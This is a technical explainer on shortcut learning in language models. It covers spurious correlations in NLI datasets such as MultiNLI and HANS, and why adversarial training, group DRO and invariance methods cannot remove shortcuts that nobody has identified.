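# Shortcut learning in language models and the limits of adversarial training against unknown correlations

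## What a shortcut is and what adversarial training does

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to solve a training task with a different rule from the one their designers intended. A classifier learns from inputs paired with correct answers, called labels. Any rule that reproduces the labels fits the training data, and some of these rules rely on surface features that merely happen to accompany the correct answer in those examples. Such a rule works only as long as new inputs resemble the training examples. "Adversarial training" is the usual name for a family of remedies, most of which involve finding or building inputs that the model gets wrong and then training it on them.

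*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that fits both the training data and new data from the same source, but fails when the source changes. Its toy example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to sort by position, so it handled new pictures of the same kind easily but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. Sorting by shape would have fitted the training pictures just as well, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary test set is drawn at random from the same collection as the training data, so all three rules would pass it.

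### One pair of sentences

Much of the research on shortcuts in text uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The possible labels are entailment (it follows), contradiction and neutral. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The hypothesis does not follow, because in the premise the actor pays the doctor.

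A model might ignore who paid whom and only check whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. It would wrongly answer "entailment" on the doctor pair, because "the", "doctor", "paid" and "actor" all occur in the premise. It would also answer "entailment" for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but this time it would be right. Only the doctor pair can distinguish word matching from tracking who paid whom, because both rules give the correct answer on the judge pair.

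A *core feature* determines the label by the definition of the task; in this example, it is who paid whom. A *spurious correlation* is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in the task itself, such as the link between word overlap and entailment. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when conditions change, such as answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap. Because the correlation is a property of the dataset and the shortcut is a property of the model, a dataset can contain a spurious correlation without a given model having learned the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition in which each example *x* has a label *y* and an attribute *a* that does not in itself predict *y*, and the spurious correlation is the association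 of *y* with *a* in the training set.

The overlap correlation is strong. McCoy and his co-authors searched MultiNLI, a widely used training set of 392,702 sentence pairs from several genres, for pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The overlap rule gives the right label for 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong one for 261, so it is right about 89% of the time it applies. The 261 are *counterexamples*, training examples on which a given shortcut gives the wrong label. They are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than they look, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can fit those 133 by learning a second crude rule, that an unmatched negation means contradiction, while keeping the overlap rule for everything else.

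### How cues get into the data

These correlations were unintentional. To build MultiNLI and its predecessor SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, researchers showed paid online workers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified the workers' habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. For true hypotheses, workers made the premise vaguer, replacing a dog with an animal or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For possibly true ones, they added a purpose or a cause. For false ones, they often inserted a negation. For example, one SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, the possibly true one is that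 she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one is that she is not taking money for them.

Even the instructions to annotators affected the data. The example in the SNLI guidelines turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly tied to entailment in the dataset. Word overlap has a similar origin, since deleting words from the premise is a quick way to write a true hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

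Gururangan and colleagues tested how well a model could do with such cues by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the MultiNLI test set whose genres match the training data, it scored 53.9% against 35.4%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of check with a neural network on ten datasets. Their model beat the most-common-label guess on six, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. On another of the six, which other researchers had generated automatically from existing annotations, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. It gained nothing on the remaining four. The problem is therefore common but not universal, and crowd workers are not its only source, although the two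 datasets they wrote showed the largest relative gains.

A hypothesis-only baseline proves that the cues exist and suffice for many examples, but not that a model given both sentences relies on them. Gururangan's group got closer to showing this by splitting the test sets into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. We would expect such a gap if the model relied on the cues, though the hard examples may also be hard for other reasons.

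The same paper explains why deleting the examples that a shortcut solves works poorly. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue that the label is not contradiction. Deletion also removes examples that teach things a model should know, such as that a dog is an animal. And because the workers used many different tricks, no single word accounts for much of the data, so anyone cleaning such a dataset has to find many cues, most of them rare.

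### HANS, a test where overlap misleads

A *challenge set*, as Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, define it, is an evaluation dataset that highlights one particularly difficult aspect of a task, such as overcoming a prominent shortcut. The best-known one for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which is where the doctor and the actor come from. McCoy and colleagues aimed it at three rules that a model might follow:

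- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The doctor pair breaks this rule.
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

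Each rule is a special case of the one above it. For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template has 1,000 generated pairs, for a total of 30,000. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly in either direction, so that a model cannot pass by rejecting absurd sentences. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

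Their strongest model was BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text and they trained further on MultiNLI. It scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% of the pairs right where the rules give the correct answer. Where the rules give the wrong answer, it scored 16% on lexical overlap, 4% on subsequence and 16% on constituent, compared with 50% for random guessing. It scored 0% on passive sentences like the one about the doctor.

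The difficulty of the sentences alone doesn't seem to explain BERT's errors. HANS is harder than it looks, since online workers averaged 76% on a sample and trained linguists 97%. But the online workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75% and 77%), while BERT's errors were almost all on non-entailed pairs, as the three rules predict. BERT also doesn't seem to have lacked the grammar. Earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which takes some grasp of which noun is the subject and which the object. McCoy and his co-authors infer, reasonably if indirectly, that BERT had the information but that training on MultiNLI did too little to make it use it.

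These scores come from a small early-2019 model that learned the task from one dataset, so they can't be used to predict how a current system would do on HANS, but the concepts are still in use. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the definition to large language models that pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and it lists both word overlap and negation as cues.

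### Three procedures with one name

Researchers use "adversarial training" to mean at least three different things, and they can't usefully argue about what it can do until they specify which one they mean.

**Training on counterexamples.** The designer adds correctly labeled examples on which a shortcut fails. These can come from templates, as in HANS, or from *counterfactual augmentation*, which adds minimally edited copies of existing examples. Some edits change the content that decides the label. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but swapping the judge and the actor in the premise changes the label to non-entailment. Other edits change the suspected shortcut and keep the label. Rewording the hypothesis as "The actor gave the judge money" preserves the entailment but leaves fewer words in common with the premise. Both methods require the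 designer to identify the cue, or at least to know which part of the sentence decides the label. When McCoy and colleagues trained models on HANS-like examples, success depended on which templates the training included.

Counterexamples can also come from a search, in which people or programs look for inputs that the current model gets wrong. The designer need not name any cue, but must still decide where to search, what counts as a failure and who supplies the right answers.

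**Training against small worst-case perturbations.** This is the meaning that prevails in research on the security of image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *L* for the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) and *S* for a set of permitted changes to the input. The inner maximum picks the change *δ* that hurts the model most, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters so that even this change does little damage. In practice the attacker takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to *S* whenever a step leaves it.

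The designer has to choose *S*. For images, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel shift by at most a small fixed amount. A low loss across all of *S* guarantees that no permitted change fools the network, but it guarantees nothing about changes outside *S*. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) similarly notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data offers no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Choosing *S* is harder for text because words do not come in small increments, so *S* has to be something like a list of permitted synonym swaps. The label *y* also stays fixed throughout, so no sensible *S*, however large, can include an edit that changes the right answer, such as swapping the judge and the actor.

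**Training a second network to erase an attribute.** In this version, the adversary is a second network. The main model turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and predicts the label from that. The second network is trained to predict a chosen attribute from the same representation, such as whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise. The main model is trained to predict the label well while making the second network fail, typically by minimising the label loss minus some multiple of the second network's loss. This method doesn't require difficult inputs, but the designer must name the attribute and supply its value for each training example. A short script can compute word overlap, but people may have to label tone or style by hand.

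### Measuring failure by group

An average score can hide a shortcut completely, so researchers measure accuracy within groups of examples. *Group labels* record whether each example contains a named shortcut feature. Each combination of group label and task label defines a group, and a model's *worst-group accuracy* is its lowest accuracy on any group. The counts below are invented for a test set of 1,000 pairs and a model that relies partly on overlap.

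| | All hypothesis words in the premise | Some hypothesis words missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Entailment** | 446 of 450 right (99%) | 40 of 50 right (80%) |
| **Non-entailment** | 15 of 50 right (30%) | 441 of 450 right (98%) |

The model gets 942 pairs right, for an average accuracy of 94.2%, but its worst-group accuracy is 30%. The doctor pair is in that worst group. A model that followed only the overlap rule would still average 90%, with 0% accuracy in two of the four groups.

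The same gap appears in milder form in real data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. BERT's test accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. It had fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, but it generalised poorly from the minority examples. Rarity alone does not explain which group has the lowest accuracy. The smallest group is entailment with negation, at 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, yet *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that the worst group for standard models tends to be neutral pairs with negation.

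Sagawa and colleagues also used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. With early stopping, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%. It needs a group label on every training example, which Ye and colleagues call a strong assumption. Sagawa and colleagues found signs that the method tolerates imperfectly specified groups, but left shifts beyond the specified groups to future work.

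Worst-group accuracy also does not test for features that nobody used to define the groups. The standard MultiNLI groups track four words: "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They do not track word overlap, and *AGRO* (2022), a paper on discovering error-prone groups automatically, adds a separate test for it. A model could do well on all six standard groups and still get the example with the doctor and the actor wrong.

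An *unknown shortcut* is one that the model uses but that nobody designing the training has identified, so it has no table column, template or attribute label. It might still fall within the training's *coverage*, the set of shortcuts that the added or edited examples break. A search for failures could find inputs on which the shortcut fails before anyone understands why, or training against a known shortcut could push the model towards the core feature and weaken its other shortcuts too. But training might also leave the unknown shortcut unchanged, or increase its influence by removing a cue the model had relied on more.

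## Theory: why the training data cannot say which correlation is spurious

A model can still rely on an unknown shortcut after training because the training examples often fit several rules equally well. Four invented sentence pairs illustrate this.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid the judge | Entailment |
| The doctor near the actor danced | The doctor danced | Entailment |
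| The judge thanked the actor | The judge thanked the doctor | Non-entailment |
| The artist slept | The lawyer ran | Non-entailment |

A model that works out who did what to whom labels all four pairs correctly, and so does a model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The training loss depends only on the answers to these pairs, so both models reach a loss of zero if they answer with full confidence. Adding more pairs in which overlap and meaning agree would not distinguish them. The HANS pair about the doctor and the actor would, but someone has to supply that pair and its label, because the four labels in the table are compatible with either label for it.

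Real cues rarely predict the label this perfectly. MultiNLI, for example, contains counterexamples to the overlap rule. Such exceptions don't show that a cue is a shortcut, because a core feature can also disagree with the recorded label when the label is wrong or the case is borderline.

### Two explanations of one dataset

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which both cues are imperfect. Each input is a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1, coloured red or green, and the label is 0 or 1. The pictures come in equal numbers from two *environments*, meaning settings in which the link between features and labels may differ, such as two hospitals or two websites. Nobody has recorded which environment each picture came from. Across the whole dataset, the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time.

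Two causal models produce these figures. In the first, the shape determines the label, with some noise, and the colour follows the label, more closely in one environment than in the other. In the second, the roles of shape and colour are reversed.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shape is core:** shape matches label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| **Shape is core:** colour matches label | 80% | 90% | 85% |
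| **Colour is core:** shape matches label | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| **Colour is core:** colour matches label | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The core feature is the one whose link to the label stays fixed across environments. In the pooled data, the two models give the same frequency for every combination of shape, colour and label. For example, both features match the label in 63.75% of pictures, whichever model is true. Even unlimited pooled data would therefore fit both models equally well.

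Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any such pooled distribution, a second causal model generates exactly the same inputs and labels, but in it at least one of the original spurious features is core. A learner that sees only inputs and labels therefore cannot identify the core features without a further assumption.

They also trained models on both versions of the digits and tested them on pictures where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Standard training scored 14.5% when shape was core and 80.1% when colour was core. It relied on colour both times, as expected, since colour is the better predictor in the pooled data. A method that infers the missing environments using a first, biased model relied on shape both times and scored 67.2% and 17.8%. A third method, given the true environment labels, worked on both versions, scoring 66.4% and 84.7%.

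*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a sharper version for the case of one core feature and one shortcut. When the two features disagree on an input, the rival causal models assign it opposite labels, so any answer is right under exactly one of them. A classifier's accuracies on these inputs under the two models therefore add up to 100%, and no improvement to the algorithm can raise both. For example, a classifier that scores 95% if shape is the core feature would score 5% if colour is.

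### What worst-case training leaves open

Adversarial training adds information that the original data lack, namely a list of changes that should not affect the answer. For text, a declared set *T* of edits, which includes leaving the text alone, takes the place of the pixel shifts in the objective of Mądry and colleagues:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{t \in T} L(\theta,\, t(x),\, y)\right]$$

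Here *t(x)* is the text after the edit *t*. The formula depends only on the model's answers to training examples and their permitted edits, so two models that give the same answers on all of those inputs get the same score, however much they differ on other inputs. The same holds for ordinary data augmentation, which replaces the maximum with an average.

If *T* contains only edits that replace a noun in both sentences, such as "judge" with "banker", the overlap stays intact and the overlap rule still has a worst-case loss of zero. A designer who suspects that overlap is spurious could add rewordings of the hypothesis. "The actor gave the judge money" still follows from the first premise in the table, and "The doctor was dancing" follows from the second, but each contains words that its premise lacks, so the overlap rule fails and the objective penalises it.

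The four pairs also fit the rule "answer 'entailment' whenever the hypothesis is shorter than the premise." Both entailed hypotheses are shorter than their premises, and both non-entailed ones are the same length. The two rewordings are still shorter than their premises, so the length rule still gets every pair right. A designer who had thought only of overlap would see the worst-case loss fall to zero and could not tell whether the model had learned to use meaning or length.

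A model may still behave well outside *T*. Its parameters are shared across all inputs, so training on some inputs can improve or worsen its answers to others. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, 2022) derives a bound on how much worse a model can do against an unforeseen attack than against the one used in training. The bound depends on how far the model's internal features move when an attacker alters the input. In experiments, adding a penalty on that movement improved robustness to unforeseen attacks, but the min-max objective does not include this penalty.

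### The ideal of a complete set

If the trouble is that *T* is incomplete, the ideal is a set that covers every shortcut. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what a model would then satisfy. Let *Z* be a property that should not influence the answer, such as the tone of a text, and let *X(z)* be the text as it would have read if *Z* had taken the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to *Z* if

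$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'.$$

A model that is invariant to every shortcut property can use only the core features, so its rule still works when the shortcuts accompany the labels more or less often.

Nobody can write out all these alternative texts, so Veitch and colleagues look for a statistical pattern that an invariant model's outputs would show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. MultiNLI's workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label caused the text. In that case, the model's outputs must be independent of *Z* among examples with the same label. When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. If a hidden common cause links *Z* to the votes, as when book reviews are both more cheerful and more often voted helpful, the outputs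 must be independent of *Z* across all examples together. Training can penalize violations of either condition.

On MultiNLI, with negation words as *Z*, the penalty that matched the causal direction clearly improved BERT's worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered its average accuracy, while the mismatched penalty gave no improvement over standard training. On a set of Amazon clothing reviews in which the label again shaped the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

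This approach needs no edited examples, but it does require a named *Z*, its value (or a stand-in) for each example, and knowledge of the causal direction. Pairs of texts and labels contain none of these. Even with all three, passing the statistical test is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. Full invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful, and a model invariant to sentiment has to ignore that detail.

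### Is every simple correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature, such as a word, and the label is spurious, which avoids having to judge features one by one. The word "amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but it can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues call a task a *competency problem* if all labels are equally likely given any single feature.

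Data that people write will almost never meet this standard. To see why, the paper models a biased writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source with two labels. When "amazing" comes with a negative label, the writer rejects the example with probability *r* and draws again. For every positive example with the word that survives, only 1 − *r* negative ones do, so the share of positive examples among those containing "amazing" is

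$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

With *r* = 0.5, that share is two thirds instead of one half. Collecting more data from the same writer does not change the share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect, so a larger dataset will contain more words with a statistically reliable link to a label.

Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI this way and found far more such links than earlier analyses, which had looked for words with extreme associations. Among the strongest were "for" and "to" with neutral, and "there" and "near" with entailment. Models also learned these links. When a model trained on SNLI was given only a single word, its probability for a label was on average 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly linked to that label than for weakly linked words. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the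 size of the effect in real sentences is uncertain.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition combines two different kinds of correlation. His toy reviews consist of a food, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious." If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "delicious" predict a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses it. Only the pizza correlation is spurious in the causal sense. It is also more likely to fail in other data, since it's easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "delicious" as criticism.

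A feature can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated verb. Then "delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often in both groups, so neither word alone predicts the label, yet changing either one flips the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that a feature must correlate with the label to count as a spurious correlation, but that this is not sufficient, and only knowledge of the task can settle whether it is spurious.

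Neither criterion handles negation in NLI well, and negation is where much of the interest in spurious correlations began. "Not" often changes whether one sentence follows from another, so a model should take it into account but not rely on it alone. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes this point about all features on which the label truly depends, and argues that they are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones like the pizza.

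In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) consider whether dataset builders should try to balance such correlations away. They accept that any word can mislead a model, and extend the argument to combinations of words. Their example has four training texts, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data are balanced for single words. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

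One could also balance pairs of words, and then triples, but eventually nothing would be left to learn. In the example, this already happens with pairs, because balancing them means adding each of the four phrases again with the opposite label, such as "very good" with a negative label. In general, a dataset balanced for every combination of features up to the length of its longest text contains no usable signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

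They also doubt that removing every unreliable association is desirable. A reader asked who the president is will assume the current one unless the context suggests another year or a television series. That assumption sometimes fails, but a system without such defaults would be worse at understanding ordinary language. They agree that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, but object to treating it as a complete solution. Gardner and colleagues' test can still find imbalances worth examining, but someone has to decide which of them a model should unlearn.

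### What can break the tie

Every solution to this problem adds information to the pairs of inputs and labels, such as a record of where each example came from. In the digit example, these records would restore the two separate environment columns and show which feature is spurious, because its correlation with the label changes between environments. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) builds a method on this contrast, because core and spurious features can look equally important within a single environment. Text seems well suited to the approach because, as *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) points out, it comes from sources as different as encyclopedias, news, social media and film subtitles.

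However, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that no amount of data is enough if the environments differ too little, and its guarantee requires each spurious component to be exposed by some difference between them. MultiNLI covers several genres, but if its workers used the same tricks in each, splitting it by genre would make word overlap look like a stable core feature. Experimenters can avoid this by constructing the environments themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does so for text by varying the strength of a planted shortcut, but this works only for a shortcut the experimenter has already chosen.

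Indirect information about the source of an example can sometimes replace the environment labels. Lin and colleagues trained a model to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities, in a dataset where smiling was spuriously linked to gender. Without access to gender labels, their method used other attributes, such as youth or eyeglasses, to split the data. Its accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6% with one attribute, the same as standard training, and 67.3% with seven. But Lin and colleagues prove that the method works only if the extra information reveals an instability in every spurious feature and the core features remain stable under every split. Checking these conditions requires prior knowledge of how the data arose.

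Group labels are more direct, but they cover only the shortcuts that somebody has named. Edits carry similar knowledge, because a person who rewords a sentence and then keeps or changes its label is indicating whether the changed words matter. A person can also edit all the core features at once. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong simplifying assumptions, the only practical way for edits to remove single-word correlations is to change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where the typical rate of label changes was 43%, the edited examples were nearly free of such correlations. In a set of film reviews, where every edit changed the label, the edited examples had about as many as the originals.

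All of these methods depend on human judgement, because somebody has to decide which property is irrelevant or which difference between sources is informative. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, defines an invariance test as one that changes a property which "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant". Some methods replace this judgement with a blanket assumption. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025), for instance, assumes that whatever feature standard training picks up is the spurious one. The paper acknowledges that this may be false and proposes checking it against data from a new environment, which again requires outside information.

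### Whether pretraining is enough

The remaining tie-breaker is the model's own inductive biases, and they support a serious objection to the whole argument. The impossibility result applies to methods that must work for every possible causal model, but a language model only has to work for human language. If pretraining biases it toward grammar over word matching, it could learn the right rule from the four pairs at the start of this section even though the labels don't require it. This objection is consistent with the views of Lin and colleagues, who attribute the successes of earlier methods to such biases. In their own experiment, standard training did well when colour happened to be the core feature.

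The objection is logically sound, so how much it matters depends on which preferences models actually have. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this directly by training the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting values of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI questions varied only from 83.6% to 84.8% across the 100 models. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

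The runs all began from the same pretrained model, but random details of the training determined how far each one relied on word overlap, so pretraining had not settled which correlation the models would use. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that those using syntax and those treating a sentence as an unordered collection of words lie in separate basins of the loss. These are two distinct solutions that both fit the training data well, and a run can end in either.

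This evidence comes from only one small model and one dataset, and it doesn't rule out that larger models have stronger and better preferences. The best runs also did much better than the worst, so BERT's pretraining may have made the syntactic solution learnable without making it the default. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest relying more on pretraining by giving a large model few or no examples of a task, instead of hundreds of thousands, which would expose it to fewer of the annotators' habits. They caution that even a few examples can contain a cue, and that pretraining text also has spurious correlations.

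A favourable preference is also hard to confirm. McCoy and his co-authors could tell the 100 models apart only because they already suspected word overlap and had HANS to test for it.

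## Theory: what happens when training covers only some shortcuts

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the training procedure determines which one a model learns. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient descent does not inherently favour the core feature, and in many settings it favours a shortcut even when the core feature alone would give every label correctly. After a designer removes one shortcut, the same procedure determines which of the remaining features the model uses.

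### Why gradient descent takes up shortcuts

Part of the explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features before complicated ones, and sometimes instead of them (the usual reference is Shah et al., 2020). In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), Yang, Gan and colleagues prove a precise version for two-layer networks. They compare features by noise-to-signal ratio, or how much a feature varies between examples relative to its typical strength. If the spurious feature has a much lower ratio than the core feature, the network's early output depends almost entirely on the spurious one, even though the core feature predicts the label better. A negation word is plausibly a low-noise feature, since "not" looks the same in every sentence, while "who did what to whom" can be expressed in many ways.

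*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes how a network learns both features throughout training in one such case. The core feature is an XOR, meaning that the label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit predicts it alone. (Eisenstein's "delicious" and "wasn't" combine in the same way.) The spurious feature is linear, so the network can use it without combining anything. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters after each small batch of examples, learns the spurious feature first and exponentially fast. A strong spurious component then slows the learning of the core feature. When the correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature still dominates after as many examples as the network would need to learn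 the XOR without it. For a correlation of fixed, lower strength, only preliminary evidence is available, and it suggests that the network can eventually learn the XOR but does not forget the shortcut.

The common name for this slowing is *gradient starvation*, from work by Pezeshki and colleagues. With the usual logistic loss, an example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability the model gives the wrong label. An example whose right label gets 50% probability therefore contributes ten times as much as one whose right label gets 95%. Once a shortcut has brought most examples to high confidence, little gradient remains for learning the core feature, and most of it comes from the few counterexamples to the shortcut.

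In *Complexity Matters* (2024), Qiu and colleagues calculate how much learning a spurious feature weakens the gradient for the core feature. In their two-layer network, after one part has learned the spurious feature, the core feature's gradient in the rest shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size, where λ is the share of examples on which the spurious feature matches the label. This leaves 36% of the gradient at λ = 0.9 and only 4% at λ = 0.99. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves a stronger result for a small convolutional network, in which the core feature's weight barely moves from its random starting value over the training period considered. Training until the network learns the core feature does not fully solve the problem either, because Qiu and colleagues found that spurious features persisted even after their networks had fully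 learned the core ones.

The *maximum-margin* account gives a further reason why longer training may not help. Suppose a core feature and a shortcut both predict every training label. The core feature takes the values ±1 and the shortcut ±2, with the sign giving the label. If gradient descent on the logistic loss runs long enough, a linear model approaches the weights that put the closest examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Using the core feature alone puts every example at distance 1. Weighting the core feature and the shortcut in the ratio 1 to 2 puts every example at distance √5, or about 2.24, so gradient descent approaches that ratio. When the shortcut later flips its sign, the score becomes 1·1 − 2·2 = −3 and the answer is wrong. Alavi credits Puli and colleagues (2023), among others, with showing that maximizing the margin leads to shortcuts even when the core feature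 is perfectly predictive.

Reliance on shortcuts also depends on the details of training, so these results do not make it inevitable. Mirzaie and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, prove for linear models that SGD suppresses spurious features. Plain gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at each step, does not do this and may increase reliance on shortcuts. They report that the effect extends to deep networks. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, find that larger update steps also help. Such settings can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts that nobody has named, but they don't guarantee a good outcome. The network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse learns the shortcut first under SGD.

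### What it costs to remove one spurious feature

Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature is often harmful. In one version of their smallest example, the model has to predict *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the core features, and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and gradient descent tends towards the set with the smallest sum of squares.

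Without *s*, the model predicts 2*z*₁ and ignores *z*₂, because it has no information about *z*₂. With *s*, it puts a weight of 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*, because the squares of these weights sum to 2, while a weight of 2 on *z*₁ alone has a square of 4. The prediction is then *z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, which happens to be exactly right, so removing the spurious feature *s* makes the model worse. If *s* had been *z*₁ − 2*z*₂, the same weights would have given 2*z*₁ − 2*z*₂, and removing *s* would have helped.

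Whether removing a spurious feature reduces the error depends on how the features behave in directions that are absent from the training data. Khani and Liang prove that no statistic computed only from the spurious feature and the target can guarantee a reduction, even when the two are independent in the dataset.

They then add a second spurious feature. The target is now 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃, the spurious features are *s*₁ = *z*₁ − 3*z*₂ and *s*₂ = *z*₁ − 3*z*₃, and the single training example again has *z*₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. The solution with the smallest weights puts 2/3 on each of *z*₁, *s*₁ and *s*₂. Removing *s*₂ raises the weights on *z*₁ and *s*₁ to 1 each, so the model relies 50% more on *s*₁. Its implied weight on *z*₂ moves from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2.

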